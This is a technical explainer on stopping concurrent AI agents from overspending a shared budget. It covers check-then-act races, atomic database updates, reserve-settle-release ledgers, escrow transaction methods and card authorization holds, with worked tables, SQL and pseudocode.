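# Enforcing a shared budget among concurrent agents: reservations, authorization holds and atomic checks

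## How do agents overspend a budget that each of them checked?

A shared budget is a single limit on the total that several agents spend. Each agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out, for example by ordering goods, paying an invoice or calling an online service that charges per request. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of a procurement agent that may spend up to $500 and a research coordinator that may make up to 100 paid calls. Either can hand parts of its work to other agents. A counter is enough for a single agent that makes one purchase at a time, because the software can subtract each purchase from the budget and refuse any that exceeds what remains. When several agents spend at the same time, their total can exceed the limit even if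 every reading of the counter is correct.

Three agents, A, B and C, share a budget of $100, and each wants to make one purchase of $60. Each agent reads the available budget (the limit minus what the agents have spent and what they have currently reserved), buys if it covers the price, and then records the spending. If the agents took turns, A would buy and record $60, and B and C would read $40 and stop. The trace below shows what can happen when they do not take turns.

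| Time | Step | Balance the agent reads | Total charged so far | Balance on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A checks | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 1 s | B checks | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 2 s | C checks | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 10 s | A pays $60 | | $60 | $100 |
| 11 s | B pays $60 | | $120 | $100 |
| 12 s | C pays $60 | | $180 | $100 |
| 13 s | A records $60 | | $180 | $40 |
| 14 s | B records $60 | | $180 | −$20 |
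| 15 s | C records $60 | | $180 | −$80 |

All three agents act on the same balance before any of them records its spending, so they overspend even though every reading in the table is correct and no agent makes an arithmetic mistake. This is a check-then-act race, a problem software engineers knew about long before language models existed. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general case, in which a resource changes between the check and the use, making the check invalid. PentesterLab's *Race Condition*, a page from a security-training site, gives a banking example in which two requests for 100 both pass against a balance of 100, and the account ends at −100. For agents that share data, *S-Bus* (2026) defines the race as a pattern of reads and writes in which two agents read the same version of a record and both commit changes based on it,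 with no fresh reading after the first commit. An auditor can find that pattern in a log without judging whether either purchase was a good idea.

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) states as a proposition that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this failure in running code in 30 of 30 trials.

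The trace above assumes that each agent subtracts $60 from whatever the record holds at that moment, so the record ends at −$80 and the overspending is visible. It can be hidden if the software instead computes the new balance from the figure it read earlier and writes the result back. A, B and C then each write "$40", and the record shows $40 available after $180 has gone out. *When Two Agents Share a Tool*, a tianpan.co blog post on concurrency bugs, describes this pattern under its database name, the lost update, and notes that it raises no error. A fourth agent could now read the $40 balance and spend it, taking the total to $220.

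### How large the overspend can be

Suppose *n* agents each see *R* remaining and each spends *c*, where *c* is no greater than *R*. Every check passes, and the agents spend *nc* in total. If *nc* is greater than *R*, they overspend by *nc* − *R*, which in the example is 3 × 60 − 100 = $80. The worst case is an overspend of (*n* − 1)*R*, when each agent spends everything it sees (*c* = *R*). With a $100 budget, three agents would then overspend by $200 and ten by $900.

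Since *R* is at least *c*, the overspend is also never more than (*n* − 1)*c*. Three agents making $1 calls can therefore exceed a $100 budget by at most $2, even if they keep spending until the money runs out. This limit holds because, at the last check that passes, the recorded spending leaves room for at least *c*, which is enough for the purchase that the check allows. At most *n* − 1 other purchases are under way but not yet recorded, and only those can push spending over the budget.

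The argument holds only if each agent records one purchase before it checks the budget for the next. If an agent starts five purchases after a single check, *n* has to count purchases in progress rather than agents. With *n* counted correctly, the race does little harm when each purchase is tiny compared with the budget, but it can multiply the spending when a single purchase takes up most of the budget.

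### Why the obvious fixes leave the race in place

An operator might give each agent its own limit. With a cap of $60 per agent, all three purchases in the trace are within their caps, but the total is still $180. Zhu and Wang point to the same gap in AIP, a protocol for agent identity and authorization. Each AIP authorization token carries a ceiling in dollars that can only shrink as one agent delegates to another. The ceiling is not a running balance, so the software that runs the agents still has to enforce the total. Separate caps do protect the budget if they add up to no more than $100, but that means dividing the money in advance, which is a different remedy with its own drawbacks.

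A faster balance display does not help either. The record in the trace stays at $100 until 13 seconds, so a display with no delay would have shown every agent the same $100. Having each agent check again just before paying would not help, because the record still shows $100 at 9 seconds. MITRE says that shortening the interval between check and use "will not fix the problem", although it may make an attack harder to carry out. MITRE instead recommends a lock, which must be in place before the check.

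Some evidence suggests that agents also make poor use of a balance they can see. Heng ran teams of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) on a benchmark task that allowed each team 20 command runs in total. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, issuing between 57 and 72 commands. Showing them the live count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused commands beyond the limit, every run stopped at exactly 20. The experiment was small, with five runs per condition and one model. It tested whether agents heed a number, not whether they overspend by acting at the same time, and a display would have to solve both problems.

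Alerts inherently arrive too late to prevent an overspend. The record in the trace first falls below zero at 14 seconds, but C has already paid at 12. Khan points out that with the budget alerts agent frameworks add after the fact, the agent notices only after paying for the call. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, warns that checking the budget only after a model's reply lets spending exceed it while tools are still running. An alert can stop the next round of purchases, but the agents have already paid for the round that triggered it.

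The remaining idea is to tell the agents to be careful, for example by checking whether anyone else is about to buy. This second check also leaves a gap before the purchase. At 5 seconds, all three agents check, see that nobody has bought anything, and go ahead. Leaving a note that says "about to spend $60" would be an improvement, but only if no other agent can act between the moment an agent reads the notes and the moment it writes its own. The note is then a reservation, and the protection comes from the software that stores it. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prompts about concurrency offer "limited and brittle guarantees".

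The trace gives reason to doubt that more capable models will settle such conflicts by talking to each other, as some people expect, because no step in it depends on how well an agent reasons. Yang and colleagues also argue that a conflict becomes nearly certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. Their argument is weaker support, because they don't measure this.

### Why language-model agents widen the gap

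The race occurs only if other agents check the budget between one agent's check and the recording of its spending. In conventional software that interval is short. Yang and colleagues put database transactions at microseconds and simple tool calls at milliseconds, whereas a language model reasons for seconds or minutes. If an agent reads the balance, compares suppliers for a minute and then buys, other agents can read the same balance at any point in that minute.

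Suppose the other agents together check the balance once a minute on average, at random times. If the gap after one agent's check lasts 5 milliseconds, the chance that at least one of their checks falls inside it is about 1 in 12,000. If the gap lasts 30 seconds, the chance is about 39%. The code has the same bug in both cases, but a developer might never see it fail with the shorter gap, while with the longer one it would fail within an afternoon.

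Developers should move the check to the end of the reasoning, immediately before the payment, but a gap will remain between the check and the recorded cost. When an agent pays for a call to a language model, the price depends on the number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) in the model's input and output, so the final price isn't available until the reply is complete. The gap therefore lasts at least as long as the call, and longer if the usage record arrives late. Faster models would shorten it, but as with the faster display, this would make a collision less likely without eliminating the race.

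### Overspending that has nothing to do with timing

Two other causes produce the same symptom, and a fix for the race does not cure them.

A repeated request can overspend the budget even when only one agent is working. Agent A sends its $60 order. The shop charges the $60, but the confirmation gets lost, so A's software sends the order again and the shop charges another $60. A has now spent $120 against a $100 budget. The record may not show this. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes software that records spending only for the attempt whose reply it keeps, which leaves out failed attempts that somebody still paid for. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. In Khan's catalogue of budget overruns and missing budget controls, retry loops account for 27 of 110 entries and overspending through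 parallel delegation for 11, though two raters agreed only moderately on such groupings.

The other cause is a wrong estimate. If A checks that $95 fits and the bill with delivery comes to $112, the check ran correctly but used the wrong amount. Model calls are prone to this. Some models produce hidden reasoning that the provider bills for, and Khan notes that the usual cap on output length does not limit it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* also reports one case in which a large attachment made the first call cost more than the software had counted. To enforce a strict limit, the check therefore has to use the maximum charge, meaning the most that an operation can cost, and that figure is hard to obtain for some operations.

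The software can also count the wrong thing. In an earlier round of Heng's experiment, a budget guard made no difference to the results. The guard tracked an internal ledger while the teams issued 22 to 67 shell commands against a limit of 20.

### Reserve, settle, release

To stop the race, the software can make a reservation, which is an amount it sets aside for one operation before the operation runs, so that no other operation can use it. The other agents have to wait only while the software makes the reservation, which takes very little time. The most direct alternative would be to lock the balance from A's check until A records its spending, but B and C would then wait while A reasons, orders and pays, which could take minutes.

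*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, distinguishes a preliminary check from a reservation. A preliminary check, the kind A, B and C made, can reject an operation that does not fit the budget, but it "holds no quota". A reservation records the operation's maximum usage before it starts. Settlement later replaces the reservation with the actual charge and returns any remainder, or release returns the whole reservation if the operation did not take place. If A reserves $60 and the purchase costs $57, settlement charges $57 and returns $3 to the budget.

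| After this step | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| A reserves $60 | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Either: A's purchase settles at $57 | $57 | $0 | $43 |
| Or: the purchase does not happen and A's reservation is released | $0 | $0 | $100 |

If B and C each ask for $60 while A's reservation stands, they find only $40 available and are refused. If A's purchase then falls through, B and C have been delayed unnecessarily. Stranded budget is money that stays reserved or allocated but unused while another agent is refused, and every remedy for overspending strands some. Returning the money too early is worse, however. *TrustBound* (2026), a system for agent-initiated payments, keeps $300 of a $500 trip budget reserved once a task has claimed it, even if the coordinator withdraws the allowance, because the work may already be under way. The system releases only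 allowances that no task has claimed.

Reservations work only if each one is an atomic check, meaning that no other agent's request can come between testing the balance and changing it. Otherwise three agents could each read $100 and each reserve $60, and the race would occur when they reserve money instead of when they spend it. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, tests the spending limits and reserves the amount in one step. *Provable Authority* (2026) uses a ledger that puts competing requests in order, so that two of them cannot read the same balance and both proceed.

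The three families of remedies differ mainly in who keeps the money while an agent is working. A central ledger is a single authoritative record that every agent must query before spending, and it performs the atomic check for all of them. An authorization hold is a reservation that a card issuer places on an account until the merchant collects the money, cancels the hold or lets it expire. Sub-allocation gives part of the budget exclusively to one agent or site, which can then spend it without requesting approval. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for agent sessions, subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's budget so that the two cannot spend the same money twice.

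## How does one shared ledger make the check and the debit a single step?

The record in a central ledger is usually a row in a database. Databases group reads and writes into transactions, which either commit, so that all their writes take effect, or roll back, so that none do. Putting the check and the debit in one transaction does not by itself stop the race. With the default settings of a widely used database, three agents can each open a transaction, read a balance of $100, record a $60 purchase and commit.

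A ledger also limits only the spending that passes through it. If agent B has the card number in its instructions, it can pay without going through the ledger, so the operator should give payment credentials to the software that performs the check, not to the model.

### Four ways to make the check atomic

A lock lets only one holder at a time work on the row that stores the balance. A's software locks the row, reads $100, writes $40 and unlocks it. B's software, which asked a moment later, waits and then reads $40. In PostgreSQL, an open-source database, the command is `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`. According to the *Explicit Locking* chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, a second transaction that uses this command on the same row waits for the lock and then receives the updated row. An ordinary `SELECT` doesn't wait and still returns $100 while A holds the lock, so every piece of code that can spend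 money needs to use `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` to read the balance.

A program can also keep the lock in its own memory. Khan tested this in a single Python program, which held the lock only during the reservation step and refunded the difference after the model replied. Such a lock has no effect on agents running in another program or on another machine.

A conditional update needs no separate read, because one statement contains both the test and the change:

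```
UPDATE budgets
SET    spent = spent + 60
WHERE  id = 'team' AND spent + 60 <= budget_limit;

-- 1 row changed:  the debit is recorded, go ahead and pay
-- 0 rows changed: not enough left, refuse
```

If A, B and C send this at the same moment, one of them, say A, reaches the row first, and the statements from B and C wait for A's transaction to finish. Once it commits, the database tests their condition again on the new version of the row, as PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* explains. Since 60 + 60 is more than 100, neither statement changes anything. If A's transaction had rolled back, B's statement would have gone ahead on the original row.

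The software has to check how many rows changed. In SQL, a statement that matches no row does not raise an error, so code that only catches errors will treat the refusal as a success and send the payment.

The database repeats the test only for the row that the statement updates, so a single statement can still let agents overspend. Suppose the ledger is a list of purchases with no running total, and the statement inserts a $60 purchase if the existing ones add up to $40 or less. If three agents run it at once, each may check a list that lacks the other two purchases, and all three will insert. The total therefore belongs in one row that every purchase has to change.

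With compare-and-set, the software reads the record, works out the new balance, and writes it only if the record hasn't changed since the read. Usually the record carries a version number that goes up with every write. Suppose A, B and C all read version 7. A's write succeeds and creates version 8, so the writes from B and C fail. B and C then reread the record, find a balance of $40, and stop. Packt's *Using optimistic locking to avoid long lock waits*, a recipe from a PostgreSQL cookbook, recommends this approach in place of `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` when long transactions keep rows locked.

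However, compare-and-set treats every change as a conflict, including harmless ones. If the three agents wanted $10 each, a conditional update would accept all three requests at the first attempt, while compare-and-set would accept one and make the other two agents try again. When *n* agents start together and keep retrying in step, they need up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 attempts in total, which is 6 for three agents and 5,050 for a hundred. Compare-and-set is still useful when the spending rule is too complicated to write as the condition of an update.

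The remaining option is a serializable transaction. The database guarantees that the transactions that commit have the same effect as if they had run one after another, so the software can read the balance, decide and write as usual. If agents' transactions conflict, the database lets one commit and rolls the others back with an error, and their software has to rerun the whole transaction.

### Which isolation settings leave a separate read and write unsafe

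The SQL standard defines four isolation levels, which determine how far concurrent transactions can affect one another. Serializable is the strictest. PostgreSQL implements three distinct levels and defaults to Read Committed. The table applies the PostgreSQL manual's rules to three overlapping $60 purchases, each with its check and write in one transaction.

| What the transaction does | Read Committed (default) | Repeatable Read | Serializable |
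|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the balance, then updates the same row | Unsafe: all three can commit | One commits, the others get an error | One commits, the others get an error |
| Adds up a list of purchases, then inserts a new one | Unsafe: all three can commit | Unsafe: all three can commit | One commits, the others get an error |
| Sends one conditional update on the total | One succeeds, the others change no row | One succeeds, the others get an error | One succeeds, the others get an error |

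Developers are most likely to misjudge the middle column, Repeatable Read, where a transaction works from a snapshot taken when it began. The database detects when two transactions update the same row, but not when each inserts a new row based on a sum that the other is about to change. In PostgreSQL's example, one transaction adds up the rows of class 1 and inserts the result into class 2, while another does the reverse. Both commit, although running them one at a time, in either order, would give a different result. A spending limit is a business rule, and the manual warns that attempts to enforce such rules at this level "are not likely to work correctly without careful use of explicit locks".

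Other databases use the same names for somewhat different behaviour, so developers need to check the manual of the one they use.

Even Serializable isolation doesn't protect the budget if the software reads the balance in one transaction and writes in another. Suppose A's software reads $100, the model compares suppliers for a minute, and the software then opens a new transaction to record the purchase. Each transaction is correct on its own, so the database reports no conflict. A also has to wait for the commit before paying, because a transaction that is later rolled back may have read a balance that no longer holds. If A pays first and the commit then fails, the rollback erases the record of the purchase, but the $60 has already been spent.

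For a single budget, the conditional update at the default level is usually the best choice. It is one short statement, it rejects a debit only when the remaining budget is too small, and it needs no code for retrying after conflicts.

### Why an agent should not hold the lock while it buys

If each purchase takes two minutes and the transaction stays open from the check until the purchase is complete, C waits four minutes for its turn, and all the agents together can make at most 30 purchases an hour, however large the budget is. PostgreSQL lets a transaction wait indefinitely for a lock unless it detects a deadlock (transactions waiting for each other's locks, so that none can continue). The PostgreSQL manual therefore advises against holding transactions open for long periods, such as while waiting for user input.

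Yang and colleagues argue that the usual alternative, optimistic methods such as compare-and-set, is no better for language models. These methods let every agent proceed, then discard the work of any agent that loses a conflict. For language models, that work is minutes of paid computation.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *CoAgent*. They ran pairs of agents on ten tasks involving office records and a live server cluster, with ten trials of each task under each method. When agents kept their locks until they finished, they deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after the other. In one traced 53-second run, an agent was suspended for about 21 seconds and then had to redo all its work. With the optimistic method, agents restarted 0.95 times per trial, were slower than agents taking turns, and used 1.83 times as many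 tokens. Without coordination, agents were fast, but only 13% of trials ended in a correct state.

These figures probably overstate the danger of deadlock for a budget, though the waiting would be just as bad. The researchers built the task pairs to conflict, and their agents locked many objects at once, whereas a simple budget is one row.

Undoing the loser's work is also harder when money is involved. The system proposed by Lyu and colleagues can reverse most actions, but it treats payments as unrecoverable and delays them until every agent earlier in the order has committed.

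*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks when wasting a model call is worse than dropping an operation. In its system, an agent that cannot get the lock drops its operation immediately instead of waiting. In tests of three concurrency methods over 900 sessions, locking eliminated the targeted anomaly in every workload, but in a task where one agent edits and another reviews, it dropped the reviewer's change every time. Applied to a $100 budget, this method would refuse C a $5 purchase while A was spending $60, even though $40 was free, because the lock covers the whole budget.

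### The algorithm and its invariant

A reservation ties up only the amount the purchase needs. To support reservations, the ledger row has three fields:

- `limit`, the most that the agents may spend in total
- `spent`, the sum of all settled charges
- `reserved`, the sum of all open reservations

A second table lists each reservation's identifier, amount and state. In the pseudocode below, *m* is the maximum charge and *a* is the actual charge.

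```
reserve(id, m):                    -- one transaction
    add m to reserved, only if spent + reserved + m <= limit
    if no row changed: refuse
    store reservation (id, m, open)

settle(id, a):                     -- one transaction, a <= m
    change reservation id from open to settled; if it is not open, stop
    subtract m from reserved and add a to spent

release(id):                       -- one transaction
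    change reservation id from open to released; if it is not open, stop
    subtract m from reserved
```

The agent pays after `reserve` commits and before `settle` begins, so no database transaction is open while the agent deals with the shop. *Agent libOS* follows this order. One transaction creates the reservation and a record of the intended action, and the software contacts the outside provider only afterward.

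The ledger must always satisfy the invariant spent + reserved ≤ limit. This holds at the start, when both fields are zero. Reserving is the only step that raises the sum, and it checks the limit first. Settling changes the sum by *a* − *m*, which is never positive as long as the charge *a* stays within the reservation *m*, and releasing lowers it by *m*. So once the ledger has accepted a reservation, it never has to refuse the settlement for lack of money.

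The ledger also has to check that a reservation is still open before releasing it. Suppose A has $60 reserved and C has $35, so `reserved` is $95. Without this check, a bug that releases A's reservation twice would reduce `reserved` to −$25, and the ledger would show $125 available from a $100 budget.

Here is the running example again, with the three requests arriving at the same times as in the original race. This time, C finds a cheaper item for $35 after being refused.

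| Time | Step | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A reserves $60 | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| 1 s | B asks for $60 and is refused | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| 2 s | C asks for $60 and is refused | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| 5 s | C reserves $35 | $0 | $95 | $5 |
| 10 s | A's purchase settles at $57 | $57 | $35 | $8 |
| 12 s | C's item is out of stock; its reservation is released | $57 | $0 | $43 |
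| 13 s | B asks for $60 again and is refused | $57 | $0 | $43 |

A and C shop at the same time without waiting for each other, and the sum of spent and reserved never exceeds $95.

Developers can use TigerBeetle, a database for financial ledgers, instead of building this themselves. TigerBeetle's *Two-Phase Transfers* describes the same steps under other names: a pending transfer reserves money, posting it settles all or part of the amount, and voiding it releases everything. An account keeps its pending and posted amounts in separate fields, and the limit check described in TigerBeetle's *create transfers* adds both to the new request. If an account has received $100 and spent $70, the database rejects a pending transfer of $50 immediately rather than at settlement. It also returns an error if a request tries to post more than the reserved amount or resolve the same transfer twice. The database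 leaves the pending transfer unchanged and records the settlement as a new transfer that points to it, so an auditor can see both.

### Where the idea came from

Databases had this problem decades before agents, when many users changed the same stock counts and cash totals at once. O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) describes two earlier solutions and extends them.

The older one is Fast Path, a feature of IBM's IMS database, whose theory dates from 1974 and 1975. A program issues a `VERIFY` request ("the quantity on hand is at least 60") and a `MODIFY` request ("subtract 60"). The database tests the `VERIFY` immediately, then tests it again when the transaction commits, and only then carries out the `MODIFY`. The database therefore locks nothing while the program runs, but passing the early test doesn't guarantee that the transaction will commit. A, B and C would all pass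 it at $100, and two of them would fail at commit, after they had done their work.

Reuter's method changes the record at the time of the request. While transactions are pending, the database no longer knows the exact balance, only the range in which it must end up. If the balance is $100 and A has $60 pending, it will be $40 if A's purchase goes through in full and $100 if it falls through. Any new request is then certain to fit, certain not to fit, or uncertain:

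| New request | Left if A's $60 goes through | Left if it falls through | Fast Path, first test | Reuter | O'Neil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | $70 | Passes | Accept | Accept |
| $60 | −$20 | $40 | Passes, may fail at commit | Wait | Refuse |
| $120 | −$80 | −$20 | Fails | Refuse | Refuse |

O'Neil keeps the range, calling its lowest value inf and its highest sup, and adds an escrow journal, which stores an entry with the record for each accepted request, showing the transaction and the amount. Before creating an entry, the database must guarantee that the update can commit at any later time, in any order, with any subset of the updates it has already accepted. This is easy to verify for a spending limit. If $60 of a $100 budget is reserved for A and $35 for C, the balance will be $5, $40, $65 or $100, depending on which updates commit. None of these is negative, and the order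 doesn't matter because the amounts are only subtracted.

In the ledger above, inf is the available budget, limit − spent − reserved, and sup is limit − spent. When A's purchase settles at $57, the unused $3 raises inf from $40 to $43 and the $57 charge lowers sup from $100 to $43, so the two are equal. A pending refund of $20 would raise sup but not inf, because the agents must not spend money that may never arrive.

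Graefe points out in *Concurrent queries and updates in summary views and their indexes* that a program can test such a range against a condition but can't read a single value from it. If the software shows agents a balance, it should show the low end of the range.

An agent can also use the high end, sup, to decide whether to retry a request. When B asks for $60 while A's reservation is open, sup is still $100, so the money may become available again and B could try later. After A settles, sup is $43, and B should stop asking unless someone refunds a charge or raises the limit. O'Neil's sample code aborts only when even the high end is too low.

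Letting B wait for the money, as Reuter's method did, can cause a deadlock. Suppose A and B each hold $40 and each wait for another $40 when only $20 is free. Neither can continue, although either could if the other released its $40. O'Neil cites a proof that detecting such deadlocks is NP-complete, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. His escrow requests return an answer at once, so they cannot deadlock.

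O'Neil was thinking of transactions that stay open while people make decisions. In his example, a clerk tells a customer that an item is in stock, but someone else buys it before the customer agrees to. The clerk needs to set the item aside for a few moments without locking the whole stock record. Similarly, a model comparing suppliers needs to set aside part of the budget while it decides, without locking the whole budget.

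O'Neil also prefers that the database administrator set the bounds for a record, so that a program with a weak test cannot damage the record. For agents, this means storing the limit in the ledger rather than in each agent's code.

Oracle's *Using Lock-Free Reservation* describes a current version of the idea. A developer declares a number column `RESERVABLE`, and transactions can then add to it or subtract from it without blocking each other. Each request adds a row to a journal table, and the database locks the balance row only briefly at commit. Early presentations used the keyword `ESCROW`, which shows the link to O'Neil, according to sstetsen-Oracle's 2023 post on Oracle's forum, *“reservable” or “escrow”?*. These reservations become actual updates when the transaction commits, so an agent that relied on them for a whole purchase would have to keep a transaction open. The algorithm above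 avoids that by committing the reservation as ordinary data.

### When a purchase has to fit several limits

A company may set limits for each agent, each team and the whole company, and perhaps for each day and month. A purchase has to fit within all of them, so an agent can spend at most the smallest amount left under any limit. Say agent A's own limit is $70, the team has its full $100, and the company has $50 left for the month. A's $60 purchase fits the first two limits but not the company's, so the ledger has to refuse it.

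If the software reserves at each level in a separate transaction, it takes $60 from A's limit and $60 from the team's, then finds that the company has too little. The two reservations hold money for a purchase that will not happen. Until the software undoes them, the team appears to have $40, and B is refused a $45 purchase that fits every limit. If the software crashes before undoing them, the money stays reserved.

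Using a separate transaction for each budget level can also cause every purchase to be refused. Suppose the team and the company each have $100 left, and A and B each want to spend $60. A's software reserves $60 from the team's budget first, while B's reserves $60 from the company's. Each then finds only $40 at its second level and gives up, although either purchase would have fitted alone. Checking all the levels before debiting any of them is worse, because it brings back the original race.

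The remedy is to put all the reservations in one transaction:

```
in one transaction:
    for each budget in (agent, team, company), always in this order:
        add 60 to reserved, only if spent + reserved + 60 <= limit
        if no row changed: roll back everything and refuse
commit, then pay
```

The fixed order prevents deadlocks. If one transaction updated the team row first and another the company row first, each could wait for the row the other had locked. PostgreSQL would detect this and abort one of them, but its manual advises avoiding the problem by always locking in the same order. Updating the agent row first and the company row last also keeps the company row, which is the busiest, locked for the shortest time.

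One update covering all three rows could replace the loop. It would change the rows with enough money and skip the others, so the software would have to roll back unless exactly three rows changed.

Settlement and release need the same treatment. If A's purchase settles at $57 and the software updates only A's row, the team and the company still have $60 reserved. *Agent libOS* applies each charge to the acting process and all its ancestors. In TigerBeetle, developers can link transfers into a chain that succeeds or fails as a unit. TigerBeetle's *Balance-invariant Transfers* uses such a chain to make a transfer conditional on a balance, and a chain of pending transfers could also reserve money at each level.

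One database transaction can cover all three levels only if their rows are in the same database. If the company's ledger is in a separate system, O'Neil's method for distributed transactions gives the same all-or-nothing result in two stages. Each site reserves its amount and saves the reservation to disk before reporting success. If every site reports success, the coordinator tells them all to commit, and if any site refuses, it tells the others to release their reservations. Slow messages can leave the $60 for that purchase idle, but other agents can continue to spend the rest.

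## How does a card authorization hold reserve money, and how can spending still exceed it?

When agents pay by card, the card issuer (the bank or payments company that provided the card) already keeps a ledger for them. It checks the account before each purchase and sets the price aside, so the operator doesn't have to build a reservation system. However, the merchant decides later how much to collect, and it can collect more than the issuer set aside. Sometimes it can collect even when the issuer set nothing aside.

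### One purchase from request to clearing

Suppose agent A orders $60 of supplies from an online shop, paying with a card on an account that contains $100. The payment also involves the acquirer, which is the shop's bank, and a network such as Visa, which carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer.

1. **Authorization request.** The shop asks for $60. The request travels through the acquirer and the network to the issuer.
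2. **Decision.** The issuer checks that the card is active and that the account has $60 available. If it approves, it reduces the available balance to $40, although no money has moved yet. Visa's *Authorization and Reversal Processing Requirements for Merchants* (2023) gives "authorization hold" as the common name for this reduction.
3. **Clearing.** When the shop has fulfilled the order, it sends the final amount through the same chain. The issuer replaces the hold with a charge. Many payment companies call this step a capture.
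4. **Reversal or expiry.** If the sale falls through, the shop should send a reversal, and the issuer then returns the $60. If the shop sends nothing, the issuer eventually lifts the hold on its own.

These steps correspond closely to those of the ledger:

| What happens | Ledger step | Spent | On hold | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| The issuer approves $60 | Reserve | $0 | $60 | $40 |
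| Either: the shop captures $60 | Settle | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Or: the shop reverses, or the hold expires | Release | $0 | $0 | $100 |

If the shop captures only $57, the ledger returns the remaining $3 as soon as the purchase settles. A card issuer can't be sure that the shop has finished, because Visa's network rules (2024) allow an online shop that sends an order in several parcels to collect for each parcel under a single authorization. In Stripe's service for businesses that issue their own cards, a partly captured authorization stays pending (*Issuing authorizations*). The $3 comes back when the shop reverses it, which Visa requires within 24 hours of completing the sale, or when the hold expires.

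### Why two cards compete for the same balance

Payment cards on the same account draw on one balance. If A and B each have a card on the $100 account, A's hold leaves $40 available for both of them, and the issuer declines B's $60 purchase even though B has never used its card. Stripe deducts each hold from the balance the business has funded for its cards, so an operator can make the account the shared budget by funding it with exactly $100.

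If the account contains $5,000 because the company also uses it for other things, the holds limit spending to $5,000 rather than to the agents' $100 budget, so all three $60 purchases can go through.

The issuer must also check the balance and deduct the money atomically. According to *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe checks the balance, may wait up to 2 seconds for the customer's own server to approve the purchase, and then deducts the money. The document does not specify whether Stripe checks the balance again when it deducts. An issuer has good reason to check again, since Visa makes US issuers responsible for paying merchants that accept a valid card. An operator who relies on the account balance as a strict limit should still ask Stripe whether it does.

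### Holds for an amount nobody knows yet

A hotel can't know at check-in what a guest will spend. In such cases Visa lets the merchant request an estimated authorization, which must be a genuine estimate of the spending and must not include tips or possible damage. If the bill grows, the merchant requests an incremental authorization for the additional amount, and if the bill is lower than estimated, it reverses the difference.

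Stripe describes a hotel that places a $100 hold and later asks for another $20 for room service. The hold rises to $120 if the card's owner approves and stays at $100 otherwise. But declining doesn't reverse the room service purchase, and the hotel may still try to collect $120.

Each increment is a new reservation and can use only money that no one else has reserved. If A has a $60 estimated hold on the $100 account and C then reserves $35, only $5 is left to cover any increase in A's bill.

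The issuer can also approve less than the merchant requested. With $40 available, a partial authorization could cover $40 of B's $60 order, and B would have to pay the other $20 some other way or cancel. Under Visa's rules, a merchant that takes part in this service may collect no more than the approved amount. B's software has to check whether the approval was partial, or B will treat the order as paid in full.

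### How long a hold can last

Until April 2024, Visa gave merchants one period in which to complete a purchase after approval, and acquirers another in which to send it for clearing. Visa's *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated To Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* (2023) announced a single period that runs from the authorization to clearing. The Visa rules set these maximums:

| Type of transaction | Calendar days from authorization |
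|---|---|
| Online, mail or phone purchase that the cardholder initiates | 10 |
| The same, if the merchant requests an extended authorization (not available through US acquirers) | 30 |
| Lodging, vehicle rental or cruise, with an estimated authorization | 30 |
| Other rentals (tools, boats, bicycles and so on) and campgrounds, with an estimated authorization | 10 |
| Other purchases in person | 5 |
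| Charges that the merchant initiates, such as subscription payments | 5 |

Some countries have their own periods for domestic purchases, such as 30 days in Japan and 2 or 4 days in India. An incremental authorization doesn't extend any of them.

These periods probably still apply in October 2026. In its *Q2 2025 Scheme Updates* (2025), the payment processor Silverflow reports one later change, which is that pre-orders count as advance payments from 18 October 2025. The 2024 rules class advance payments as merchant-initiated charges, with a 5-day period. Visa's news summaries for merchants from September 2025 to May 2026 mention no change to the periods, but they cover only selected announcements.

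The periods apply to the merchant and its acquirer and don't determine when the issuer lifts the hold. For example, approving an increment extends a hold's expiry date at Stripe, even though Visa's rules give the merchant no more time.

A merchant can still collect after a hold expires. Stripe returns the money to the balance but keeps the authorized amount on record in case of a late capture. Suppose A's supplier is slow and the $60 hold expires. The account shows $100 again, and B spends $60. The supplier then ships A's order and captures its $60, so the agents have spent $120. The ledger algorithm prevents this by settling only reservations that are still open.

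Merchants can also tie up money for too long. If a shop cancels A's order and forgets to reverse the hold, B may be refused for days. Visa requires the reversal within 24 hours of the cancellation. According to Visa's 2023 guide, US merchants pay a fee for approved authorizations that never match a settled transaction, and the issuer may keep the hold for longer or hold the money twice if the merchant's messages lack matching identifiers.

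### Charges larger than the hold

The ledger's invariant depends on the actual charge staying within the reservation, which card networks don't guarantee. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, which covers cards that businesses give to AI agents, describes a merchant that authorizes $75 and then settles $92. A restaurant might have added a tip, or the merchant might have processed the wrong amount.

Network rules permit some of these differences. Visa's *Expanded Eligibility for Estimates and Incremental Authorizations* (2019) allowed online grocers to collect up to 15% more than they had authorized without requesting another authorization, as long as they hadn't used incremental authorizations for that order. If A's $60 were an online grocery order and C had reserved the usual $35, the grocer could capture $69, bringing the total to $104.

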